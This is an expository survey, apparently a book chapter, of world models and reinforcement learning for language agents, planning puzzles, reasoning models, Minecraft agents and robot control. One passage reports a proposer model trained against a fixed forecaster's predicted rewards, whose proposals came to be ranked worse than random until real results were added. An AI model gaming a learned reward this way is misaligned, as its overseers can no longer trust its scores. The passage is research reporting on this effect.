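A transition model can also help an agent at the moment of choice, as it helped the robot vacuum cleaner. If W(s, a) is the predicted state after action a in state s, and V estimates the chance of success from a state, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate,

a* = argmax V(W(s, a)).

Suppose that a web agent has to buy a blue mug for at most $15. It is looking at a white mug for $12 that also comes in blue. It considers three clicks, with invented scores:

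| Click | Predicted result | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Buy now | An order for a white mug | 0 |
| Blue | The same page with blue selected, still $12 | 0.9 |
| Back to results | A list of other mugs | 0.4 |

The agent clicks on "Blue". The blue mug costs $17, but the model predicted $12 because it carried over the old price. If the agent reads the real page before its next click, it notices the price and has wasted one click. If it had planned two clicks ahead, the second prediction would have started from the imagined page, and buying the mug would have looked like a success. An agent that made both clicks without checking the real page would have bought a mug it was told not to buy. This can happen even if the second prediction is correct for the imagined page, since a $12 blue mug would have met the request.

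Checking just before an irreversible step can still help. Li and colleagues had agents in WebShop use a fine-tuned language model to simulate the checkout before each purchase, and buy only if the model predicted success. With up to ten such checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29% to 35%. Stronger agents gained less. GPT-5 went from 51% to 53%, and with up to 50 checks its rate was only 51.5%. The fine-tuned model had learned what the shop accepts from GPT-4o's recorded sessions, in addition to whatever it had learned from text.

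Planning also makes errors more likely to matter, because it selects the action with the highest estimated score. If three clicks are equally good and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the highest estimate is too high seven times out of eight. Training an agent on predicted results repeats this selection thousands of times.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, observed the effect in AI research. They trained one language model to propose changes to how other models learn. Running every proposal would have taken over a million chip-hours, so they based the reward on a second language model's forecast of the improvement. The forecaster's weights stayed fixed, and it relied on its general training and a set of real experimental results in its prompt. As the first model changed, the forecaster's ranking of that model's proposals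 became worse than random. Periodically running some of the highest-rated proposals and adding the measured results to the prompt largely prevented this. The final system's proposals improved held-out models more than GPT-6-sol's proposals did, even though GPT-6-sol is a much stronger general model and even when it had 300 real results to consult.

### Training one model to act and to predict

An agent doesn't need a separate simulator if it learns to predict consequences itself. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), the agent tries its own actions at points along an expert's recorded path and learns to predict what follows each one. The method needs no rewards and uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, with the environment's replies as the text. Li and colleagues similarly trained an agent to predict replies before teaching it to act, and it reached a higher success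 rate after reinforcement learning in both ALFWorld and SciWorld.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, combined the two kinds of learning in a single stage. During reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict the replies to its own actions, leaving out the quarter of them that it chose with the most confidence:

L = L_reward + λ L_prediction,

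where the weight λ shrinks as the agent gets better at the task. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, this raised success from 70.0% to 77.9% in ALFWorld and from 60.6% to 68.6% in WebShop. When the researchers shuffled the replies so that they no longer belonged to the actions, success was 72.2% and 61.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from learning what actions do, and little from extra practice with the environment's language.

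With the usual pretraining loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, the agent reached 57.2% in WebShop, which was worse than reinforcement learning alone. Replies contain unpredictable details such as product codes, and this loss concentrates on them. The size of its gradient on the correct token's logit is 1 − p, which is 0.99 for a code with a probability of 0.01. Lu and colleagues instead used 1 − p as the loss, which reduces the gradient to p(1 − p), or about 0.01 for the same code. The result supports LeCun's complaint about predicting every detail, even though the data here are text.

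Llama-3.2-3B succeeded in 4.0% of WebShop tasks after reinforcement learning alone, because it almost never earned a reward to learn from. When the prediction task was added to its training, it succeeded in 62.2%. Failed attempts still show what each action did, so the model can learn from them to predict outcomes. As Sutton argues, an agent does not learn its transition model from reward.

The Qwen team went further by taking a model that had already learned to use tools and applying reinforcement learning only to predicting replies, one at a time, with no practice at acting. The model's success rate rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on real terminal tasks and from 64.5% to 67.9% on a set of programming problems. When it forecast a reply in its written reasoning, the forecast was right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%. But *Qwen-AgentWorld* does not compare this training with an equal amount of reinforcement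 learning on another task, which might also have improved the model's reasoning.

Knowing what an action will change does not settle whether the change is worth having. Opening a cupboard may produce a long list of irrelevant objects, while heating a mug produces one short line and may complete the task. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, therefore added a critic, a network that learns from the agent's own results to estimate its chance of success from any state. In ALFWorld, the agent proposed four actions at each step and took one of them. The researchers varied how it chose:

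| Method of choosing | Success |
|---|---|
| The most common of the four proposals | 56.9% |
| The critic, with results predicted by an untrained language model | 61.7% |
| The critic, with results predicted by a model trained on the environment | 66.4% |
| The critic, with the true results | 70.4% |

The untrained model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had ordinary pretraining and instruction tuning but no training on ALFWorld. It supplied about half of the gain from imagined results, and interaction data supplied the rest. The trained model predicted the reply exactly in 99.7% of cases where the reply followed from what the agent had already seen, but in only 26% of cases where the action revealed something new. Training can teach a model what drawers usually contain, but not what is in a particular unopened drawer. The critic also limited performance. Even with true results, it ranked only 57% of pairs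 of actions correctly, though it did much better when its two estimates were far apart.

Gao and colleagues then used these comparisons to train the agent, which afterwards acted without a world model or a critic. With similar amounts of real interaction, success rose from 63.5% to 87.5% in ALFWorld and from 39.3% to 52.9% in ScienceWorld (Li and colleagues' SciWorld). Several other improvements to reinforcement learning did about as well in ALFWorld, but the best of them reached only 46.5% in ScienceWorld. Lu and colleagues' method, which elicits predictions without evaluating them, brought no gain in ScienceWorld. The extra learning took about three times as much computing. The world model also needed continual updates. In the one run where it stopped learning after its first training, ScienceWorld success was 38.7%, compared with 47.2% for the same version with updates.

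### A perfect simulator that agents leave alone

In all these successes, researchers decided when the model should predict and what to do with the prediction. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, left both decisions to the agent. At each step, it could carry out an action or try it in a simulator first. They tested nine models that handle both images and text, including GPT-5, on tasks such as pushing boxes, moving objects with a robot arm and navigating a house. In these tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions could not be wrong.

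Most models except the GPT-5 models did slightly worse on average with the simulator than without it. Some used it in fewer than 1% of cases. Larger GPT models used it less than smaller ones, apparently because they relied on their own reasoning. Requiring agents to use it did not reliably help, since they still had to choose which actions to try and interpret the results. They sometimes simulated a single future when they needed to compare several, or chose a confident guess over the simulation's result.

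Qian and colleagues did not train the models with the simulator, so the models' behavior came from text and from their developers' later training. Human writing contains many plans and many results, but few step-by-step records of people testing an action in a faithful copy of the world before taking it. This may be one reason the models used the simulator so little, and if so, practice with one should help. The experiment does not test this explanation, but it does show that an agent can have access to a perfect transition model and still choose its actions no better than without it.

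## Planning puzzles and reasoning models: what reinforcement learning adds to pretraining

The agents that had a perfect simulator but didn't use it lacked the skill of finding a good sequence of actions. Planning puzzles test that skill in text. The prompt states what each action requires and what it changes, so a model doesn't need to have learned these rules from its training text. Language models were unreliable at such puzzles until developers began applying reinforcement learning to problems whose answers a program can check, so the puzzles are useful for studying what that training adds to pretraining.

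### Blocks under other names

In Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks one at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) contains 600 Blocksworld puzzles, and software checks every plan. In one puzzle with four blocks, the blue block is on the orange one, the red and yellow blocks are on the table, and the goal is to have the orange block on the blue one.

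The benchmark also has disguised versions, which keep the rules but replace the names with unrelated words. "Block b is on block c" becomes "object b craves object c", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". The plan for the four-block puzzle is the same in both:

| Ordinary version | Disguised version |
|---|---|
| Unstack the blue block from the orange block | Feast object b from object c |
| Put down the blue block | Succumb object b |
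| Pick up the orange block | Attack object c |
| Stack the orange block on the blue block | Overcome object c from object b |

The two versions are equally easy for conventional planning software, which uses only the rules, but the disguised version was harder for early language models. Even on the ordinary puzzles, GPT-4 solved only 34% when the prompt included a worked example, and it correctly predicted the result of a given series of actions 32% of the time. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that the best model without special training in reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 63% of the ordinary puzzles and less than 1% of the disguised ones when given no example.

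They also tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. It solved 98% of the ordinary puzzles, 53% of the disguised ones and 37% of a version that used random strings as names. It solved only 24% of 110 larger ordinary puzzles, which needed at least 20 steps.

### What the drop under renaming means

Valmeekam and colleagues took the collapse in the older models' performance as a sign that they retrieve approximate matches from their training text instead of planning. The drop shows that their success depended on the words, but not that they had memorised the plans, because familiar words can help in other ways. A model trained on a lot of text about hands and tables may keep better track of which block is free, and ordinary words are easier to process than random strings.

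Failure to recognise the puzzle is only part of the explanation. When the prompt included a key for translating the disguised terms back into blocks, GPT-4 still solved only 10%. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) renamed the terms of Blocksworld gradually. A language model's success rate fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40% with all of them replaced. The model always answered, but it produced more malformed actions and more actions that the rules did not allow at that point, which suggests it had trouble applying the rules under unfamiliar names.

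Puzzles that use misleading words can be harder to solve than puzzles that use meaningless ones. *EvoPlan* (2026) describes a planning system built around a language model. With gpt-oss-120b, the system solved every puzzle that used random strings but only 77% of those that used misleading English words. o1-preview did better with misleading words than with random strings, although its two tests also differed in how they presented the rules.

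### Where planning stands in 2026

Language models can now plan, contrary to earlier conclusions. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), later extended to models from 2026, tested models on 360 newly generated tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld, deliveries and the box-pushing game Sokoban. Some Blocksworld tasks have hundreds of blocks, and some plans have more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The best conventional planner, Scorpion Maidu, had 30 minutes for each task.

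| System | Solved with original names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer tasks when random names replaced the original ones. Recall could still have helped, because in its written reasoning the model often identified the disguised domain from its structure. It did so for Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other domains, where the number of tasks it solved fell from 104 to 97. It never identified the remaining four, but its total there also fell by only seven, from 141 to 134. Recognition therefore cannot account for most of its success.

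The model solved all 45 tasks in one domain, but only 16 in a domain about planetary rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. It also used far more computing than the conventional planners, which typically finish within seconds on a single processor core.

Other kinds of planning remain harder. On the spatial puzzles of *MindTopo* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 82% of the easy planning tasks, which people almost always solve, and 18% of the hard ones. On *PlanBench-XL* (2026), which tests long tasks with large collections of software tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% and most other models scored less than 60%.

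Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training on reasoning problems probably explains its lead over GPT-4.1. But the two models may differ in many other ways, so we cannot tell from their scores how much of the lead comes from reinforcement learning and how much from better pretraining.

### Reinforcement learning on a base model

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, offers a cleaner comparison. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to a base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed a simple format. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the model's accuracy on single attempts rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most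 common of several answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%.

R1-Zero's responses became longer during training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Its responses also mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read, so DeepSeek added further stages of training to produce DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, so R1-Zero already had nearly all of DeepSeek-R1's skill on this test.

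The learning rule makes it clear why the base model mattered. For each problem, the model produces a group of attempts. An attempt with reward r receives the score

A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

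A base model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time will solve it at least once in eight attempts about 74% of the time, whereas a network with random weights would almost never solve it. Pretraining thus supplies the first successes, as human games did for AlphaStar. Guo and colleagues also credit the potential of pretrained models, which they think developers can unlock with hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power.

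### Counting every problem a model can solve

"Unlock" suggests that the ability was already there. To test this, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. The base model solves A in 10% of attempts and B in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 90% of attempts but never solves B.

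| | Average pass@1 | Average pass@10 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | 42% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is much better at a single attempt, but the base model can solve more of the test given enough attempts. Researchers don't know p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so they draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k of the n includes at least one correct attempt.

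Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
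| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of them among the 23. For two of the problems, Yue and colleagues also calculated how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that they were among the kinds it was already likely to write. They concluded that reinforcement learning made successful reasoning more frequent but added no new kinds of reasoning. When the trained model's answers were made as varied as the base model's, the base model still solved more problems given many attempts at each.

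Many of the trained models in this comparison came from the *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) project, which reached the opposite conclusion, that the training is a real improvement and "not merely reranking." The disagreement is about how to interpret success at large k and whether these models and problems are typical.

### Lucky guesses and longer training

When k is large, a model has many chances to reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. Yue and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. That many random guesses at a problem would have a 64% chance of including the right answer.

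They therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. The base model produced at least one valid argument for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model did so for four of six. These samples are small. The programming results are stronger evidence, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck, and the base curves overtook the trained ones on those problems too. In most of the programming experiments, however, the starting model had already been instruction-tuned.

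One base-model solution that Yue and colleagues print as correct shows how hard it can be to judge whether a right answer came from sound reasoning. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924, which is 100 too low. It then subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the errors cancel and it gets the right answer, 73. But its equation is sound, and it had abandoned an earlier attempt because that gave a negative number of residents. So a base model could already check for errors, an ability that looked like a product of reinforcement learning in R1-Zero.

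Longer training may also change the result. Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 fall throughout their 450-step run, but they left open whether a model trained on a larger scale could eventually surpass its base model. ProRL, a study by Liu and colleagues, reported that prolonged training produced large gains on invented reasoning tasks on which its base models did badly. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), also cites work in which trained models produced solutions absent from the base model. It adds that reinforcement learning seems to extend what a model can do only if earlier training has supplied the basic skills.

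### Problems just out of reach

The best evidence comes from a study that controlled the pretraining as well. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small networks from scratch on invented arithmetic word problems, such as working out the number of animals in a zoo. The pretraining problems took 2 to 10 operations to solve. A solution counted only if every step was correct, which ruled out lucky guesses.

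On problems of up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as in Yue and colleagues' results. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both at that length and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved. Training on problems that were much too hard or already familiar did not bring these gains. Reinforcement learning can add solutions that the base model could not produce in 128 attempts, if the training includes some problems that the model can only just solve.

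Training can have this effect just by making existing skills more reliable. Suppose a base model gets each step of a solution right 90% of the time, training raises this to 99%, and errors cannot be repaired. Success then rises from 12% to 82% on a 20-step task, and from about one in 1.4 billion to 13% on a 200-step task. Training has added no new skills for individual steps, but no practical number of attempts would have revealed the base model's ability to do the longer task.

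Zhang and colleagues also varied the pretraining data by adding a second setting for the stories, but only in the simplest problems, which had two operations. When these problems made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, reinforcement learning failed in the new setting, even though half of the practice problems came from it. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. The base model had never seen a long problem in the new setting, but it had seen the basic steps there and had learned to solve long problems in the first setting.

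A model most needs to learn from the problems it never solves, but these provide no successes to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can move the boundary of what the model can solve by leading it toward these problems through easier ones.

Pass@1 is often the more relevant measure of goal-directed competence. A model that finds a valid plan once in 256 attempts is of little use unless a program can pick out that plan before anyone acts on it, as in Blocksworld. Reinforcement learning creates much of the reliability that competence requires, whether or not it creates new reasoning.

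### Learning from one's own mistakes

Reinforcement learning also differs from imitation in that the model learns from its own attempts. Expert plans for Blocksworld never include picking up a block from under another. If the model makes that error in its own plan, the plan fails and training makes the error less likely. The same process can correct drift and self-delusion. A model that makes a mistake and recovers still earns the full reward, so training favours noticing the mistake.

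However, a reward based only on the final answer does not depend on whether the steps were right, so the solution with two cancelling errors would have earned the full reward. When Zhang and colleagues also rewarded correct steps, pass@1 on problems with 15 to 20 operations rose by 4 to 5 percentage points.

Stechly and Kambhampati (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that the usual method is barely reinforcement learning. The method defines states and actions purely in terms of text, as Dubois does, and spreads the final reward evenly over all the tokens. Under these assumptions, they say, it reduces to a form of supervised learning in which the model trains on its own attempts according to their outcome. They add that the method indirectly encourages longer responses, because doubling the length of a wrong answer halves the penalty per token. R1-Zero's growing responses are therefore weak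 evidence that it was learning to think, although this length incentive does not explain its rising accuracy.

This criticism makes the method look less like Sutton's learning from the world, since the only outside feedback comes at the end of each attempt. The method still differs from imitating people because the model generates its own attempts, and these change as the model improves, much as the search that AlphaGo Zero learned to copy improved with its network.

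Once one model has learned in this way, others can train on its attempts as passive data. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes DeepSeek's comparison of two 32-billion-parameter models. The model trained on solutions written by the much larger R1 scored 72.6% on the AIME, while the one trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on R1's solutions beat its base model at every k they tested. Imitation worked better for a small model, but it relied on solutions that reinforcement learning had helped produce.

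### Experiments that separate the contributions

A difference between two finished models cannot settle how much each stage contributed. Several more specific comparisons can:

- *Test the same model before and after reinforcement learning.* Guo and colleagues did this for single attempts, and Yue and colleagues for many. Google and OpenAI do not publish the base models behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, so outsiders cannot repeat the test on the models that plan well.
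- *Change the pretraining and keep the reinforcement learning fixed.* Zhang and colleagues did this with the second story setting, but their networks had only 100 million parameters and knew nothing except arithmetic stories.
- *Spend the same computing on prediction or on reward.* Zhang and colleagues gave networks either more next-token training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, reinforcement learning on such problems, or a mixture. Mostly prediction with a little reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems of that length. A larger share of reinforcement learning worked better on the longest ones.
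- *Remove the failures.* *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) sets reinforcement learning against training on the model's successful attempts alone, with the same problems and the same reward. This isolates what a model gains from its mistakes.
- *Start from random weights.* This would show what reward can do without any pretraining. Yue and colleagues expect it to be nearly impossible in language.

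None of the planning studies above compares a base model with its reinforcement-trained version on disguised Blocksworld. Such a test would suit the dispute well because the new names would limit recall, and a checker follows every step of a plan, so a model could not get credit for a right answer reached by wrong reasoning. Researchers could also lengthen the puzzles until the base model stopped succeeding at any practical k, then test whether training on slightly shorter puzzles enabled it to solve the longer ones.

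## Minecraft and robots: learning to act from video

A planning puzzle comes with a written description of what every action does. Video shows the results of actions in much more detail than text, but ordinary video doesn't record the actions, just as the dashcam footage didn't record the angle of the steering wheel. Recordings that include actions take a lot of work to make. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer explains that somebody usually steers a robot through a task by remote control hundreds of times before a model can learn it.

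### Three ways to supply the actions

Besides a policy and a transition model, or forward model, a system can learn what Zhu calls an inverse model, P(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ₊₁). It works out which action aₜ led from the history so far, hₜ, to the next observation, oₜ₊₁. All three require some recordings with actions. Three projects used such recordings in different ways:

1. *Infer the missing actions and copy them.* Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, an OpenAI project, trained an inverse model on a small set of labelled recordings of the video game Minecraft. They used it to label videos from the internet, then cloned the players' behaviour.
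2. *Learn a forward model and practise inside it.* Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind system that learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training.
3. *Learn from video first, and learn what actions do afterwards.* Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, pretrained a network on internet video and then added a little robot data. The work comes from Meta, and LeCun is one of its authors.

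| System | Video without actions | Recordings with actions | The system's own practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | about 70,000 hours | 1,962 hours | about 194,000 hours, in the last stage only |
| Dreamer 4 | none for the diamond result | 2,541 hours | none |
| V-JEPA 2 | over 1 million hours | under 62 hours | none |

### Guessing which keys the players pressed

Minecraft players explore a randomly generated world made of blocks. To get a diamond, a player first gathers wood to make a wooden pickaxe, which can dig stone. The player then uses the stone to make a pickaxe that can dig iron ore, and smelts the ore in a furnace to make an iron pickaxe that can dig diamonds. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 keyboard and mouse actions, to do this. Chopping a single log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, so a policy that attacked at random half the time would succeed about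 once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

An inverse model has an easier task than a policy because it can see what happened next. Suppose that players who face a tree chop it half the time and walk on half the time. Even a perfect policy can give chopping a probability of only 0.5. Now suppose that cracks appear in the trunk, which happens after 98% of chops and 1% of steps forward. The probability that the player chopped is then

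(0.5 × 0.98)/(0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99.

Baker and colleagues hired people to play Minecraft while software logged their keys and mouse movements. An inverse model trained on 1,962 hours of this play correctly identified 90.6% of keypresses in new recordings. It needed roughly a hundredth as much data as a behavioural clone to reach the same accuracy. The researchers used the inverse model to label about 70,000 hours of internet video, then trained a behavioural clone on the labelled video.

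The clone could chop trees, swim and hunt, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables in an average hour, compared with 5.44 for the hired players. Much larger gains came from reinforcement learning, which rewarded each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe over about 1.3 million ten-minute games. The outcome depended on where this training started:

- *Random weights.* The agent earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably.
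- *The clone.* The agent learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces, but not to smelt the iron.
- *The clone after further training on videos of the early game.* The agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People with the same goal and time limit did so in 57%, 15% and 12% of games.

Like AlphaStar, the last agent also needed a penalty for departing from the clone's behaviour. Without the penalty, it forgot how to do the later steps while it was still learning the earlier ones.

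The method seems to have needed only a little labelled play. In a smaller test, clones improved little when the inverse model was trained on more than 100 hours of it, and Baker and colleagues put the cost of enough labelled play at about $2,000. The internet video contributed more. Clones trained directly on up to 1,000 hours of labelled play made no crafting tables, and clones first made them after training on more than 5,000 hours of internet video.

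A later result makes the internet video look less essential. Hafner and colleagues trained a newer kind of clone without it, using only the relevant parts of the hired players' recordings. Their clone made a wooden pickaxe in 34% of hour-long games, while OpenAI's made none, even after extra training on the early game. Better methods and carefully chosen recordings more than compensated for the lack of internet video.

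### Practising in a learned copy of the game

Dreamer 4 learned from the hired players' recordings alone, in three stages. It first learned to predict each frame, in compressed form, from the earlier frames and the player's actions. It then learned to predict the players' actions and whether a task had succeeded. In the final stage, the policy was trained by reinforcement learning using only predictions. The policy chose actions, the forward model predicted what the screen would show, and the success predictor supplied the reward.

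In 1,000 hour-long games, Dreamer 4 found a diamond in seven. Hafner and colleagues also tested versions that lacked parts of its training:

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone trained from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Clone built on Gemma 3, a model pretrained on text and images | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Clone built on Dreamer 4's forward model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
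| Dreamer 4, with imagined practice | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Imagined practice mattered most for the hardest items, which fits the idea that a policy needs to learn from its own actions. The table also shows a benefit from pretraining. Starting from Gemma 3, which had been trained on text and images, raised the share of games in which the agent obtained an iron pickaxe from 0.6% to 11.2%. Learning to predict the game itself helped more, although the forward model was also trained on recordings that the other clones had not been given.

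The diamond result depended partly on the researchers' knowledge of the game. During the test, a fixed list determined the agent's next task, from mining logs to mining diamonds. The agent had to carry out each task but did not have to plan the sequence.

Dreamer 4's forward model is good evidence that recordings can teach a network what actions do. To test the model, people tried to complete 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall. They completed 14, compared with 5 in the large version of Oasis, an earlier model of Minecraft. When a player placed a few blocks in Oasis, large structures that the player had not built soon appeared. Oasis seems to have continued the scene as recorded players usually would, instead of following this player's actions.

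Hafner and colleagues took two precautions against similar mistakes. They did not give the forward model information about the current task, because it might have learned that players looking for diamonds tend to find them, and then predicted a diamond whatever the agent did. They also trained the model on an even sample of the recordings, because a sample weighted toward successes would have made its predictions too optimistic. Minecraft also helps, because most of what guides a player is visible on the screen, unlike the expert's knowledge in the box game.

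The copy is still far from perfect. The model can use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

In a separate test, Hafner and colleagues trained the model on all the video but gave it the actions for only 100 hours. By two measures of how closely its predicted frames matched real ones, it achieved 85% and 100% of the benefit of training with every action. With 10 hours of actions, it achieved 53% and 75%. It also achieved about 80% of the benefit in two regions of the game for which its training data included video but no actions. Most of what the model learned about how the game looks and changes therefore came from video without actions. But these scores measure image similarity, and the agent that found diamonds used a model trained with all the actions.

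*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes Dreamer 3, an earlier system that learned by control from the start. It learned a model of the game while playing and used no human data. Every version trained on Minecraft also found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, which is less than the length of the recordings Dreamer 4 used. But Dreamer 3 received a list of its inventory and could craft an item with a single command, while OpenAI's agent had to drag items with a mouse. As in StarCraft, the number of possible actions seems to determine whether learning from scratch is practical.

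### Moving a robot arm toward a picture

V-JEPA 2 uses LeCun's design, which predicts abstract states instead of images. Assran and colleagues first hid parts of internet videos and trained the network to predict an abstract description of the missing parts, without using any actions. They then froze the encoder, which turns an image into such a description, and trained a second network to predict how a robot arm's movements would change the description. This second network learned from less than 62 hours of recordings, which included failed attempts. Each action was seven numbers giving the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening over a quarter of a second.

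To give the robot a goal, the researchers show it a picture x_g of the desired result. If x is the current camera image, s the arm's position, E the encoder and P the second network, the software looks for the action a that minimises

‖P(a, s, E(x)) − E(x_g)‖,

the distance between the predicted state and the state in the picture. It compares 800 candidate actions, refines them over ten rounds, carries out the best and takes a new image. Choosing each action takes about 16 seconds.

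Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten attempts per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a behavioural clone pretrained on more than a million robot recordings.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
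| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

The exact rates are uncertain with so few attempts. For example, the system did better at picking up and placing the box than at simply grasping it. The researchers helped the system on the last two tasks by supplying three pictures in turn, the first of which showed the object already in the gripper. They also tried several camera positions and kept one that worked well.

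Because the encoder was frozen, the robot data taught the system what its movements do but did not change how it represents scenes, which it had learned from video and images. V-JEPA 2's second network learned from only 23,000 robot recordings, so the video may have greatly reduced the amount of robot data needed. The comparison with Octo cannot confirm this, because Octo copies actions instead of planning them as V-JEPA 2 does. Training the same planner without internet video would be a better test.

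A comparison with Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, supports LeCun's preference for abstract states. After training on the same collection of robot data, Cosmos reached a position in 80% of attempts but never picked up and placed an object. It took four minutes to choose each action, even though it considered only a tenth as many candidates. That smaller search may explain part of its failure.

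### Whether video generators learn physical laws

A forward model is most useful to a planner if it stays accurate in situations that nobody recorded. In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested this with simulated videos of simple shapes that moved at a constant speed, collided or fell along a curve. Their video generators predicted the motion accurately for speeds and sizes within the range of the training videos, but not outside it, and making the generators larger did not fix this. The generators seemed to imitate the nearest training example. After training on videos of red balls and blue squares, a generator shown a blue ball turned it into a blue square. More varied training improved predictions for new combinations of familiar objects.

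Testing for physical laws is harder in realistic video. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when a generated video shows an apple falling, the model may have captured the physics of the scene or may only be following the text prompt. *WorldModelBench* (2025) scores videos on five physical rules, such as whether solid objects pass through each other and whether liquids flow naturally. A high score means a video looks physically possible, which is not enough for planning. A generated video can show a gripper lifting a cup without breaking any law of physics, even if the real gripper would have missed the rim.

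### Language models in control of a robot

General language models now do better on some robot tests than systems designed for robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and details.

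OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. But together the models got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into a washing machine.

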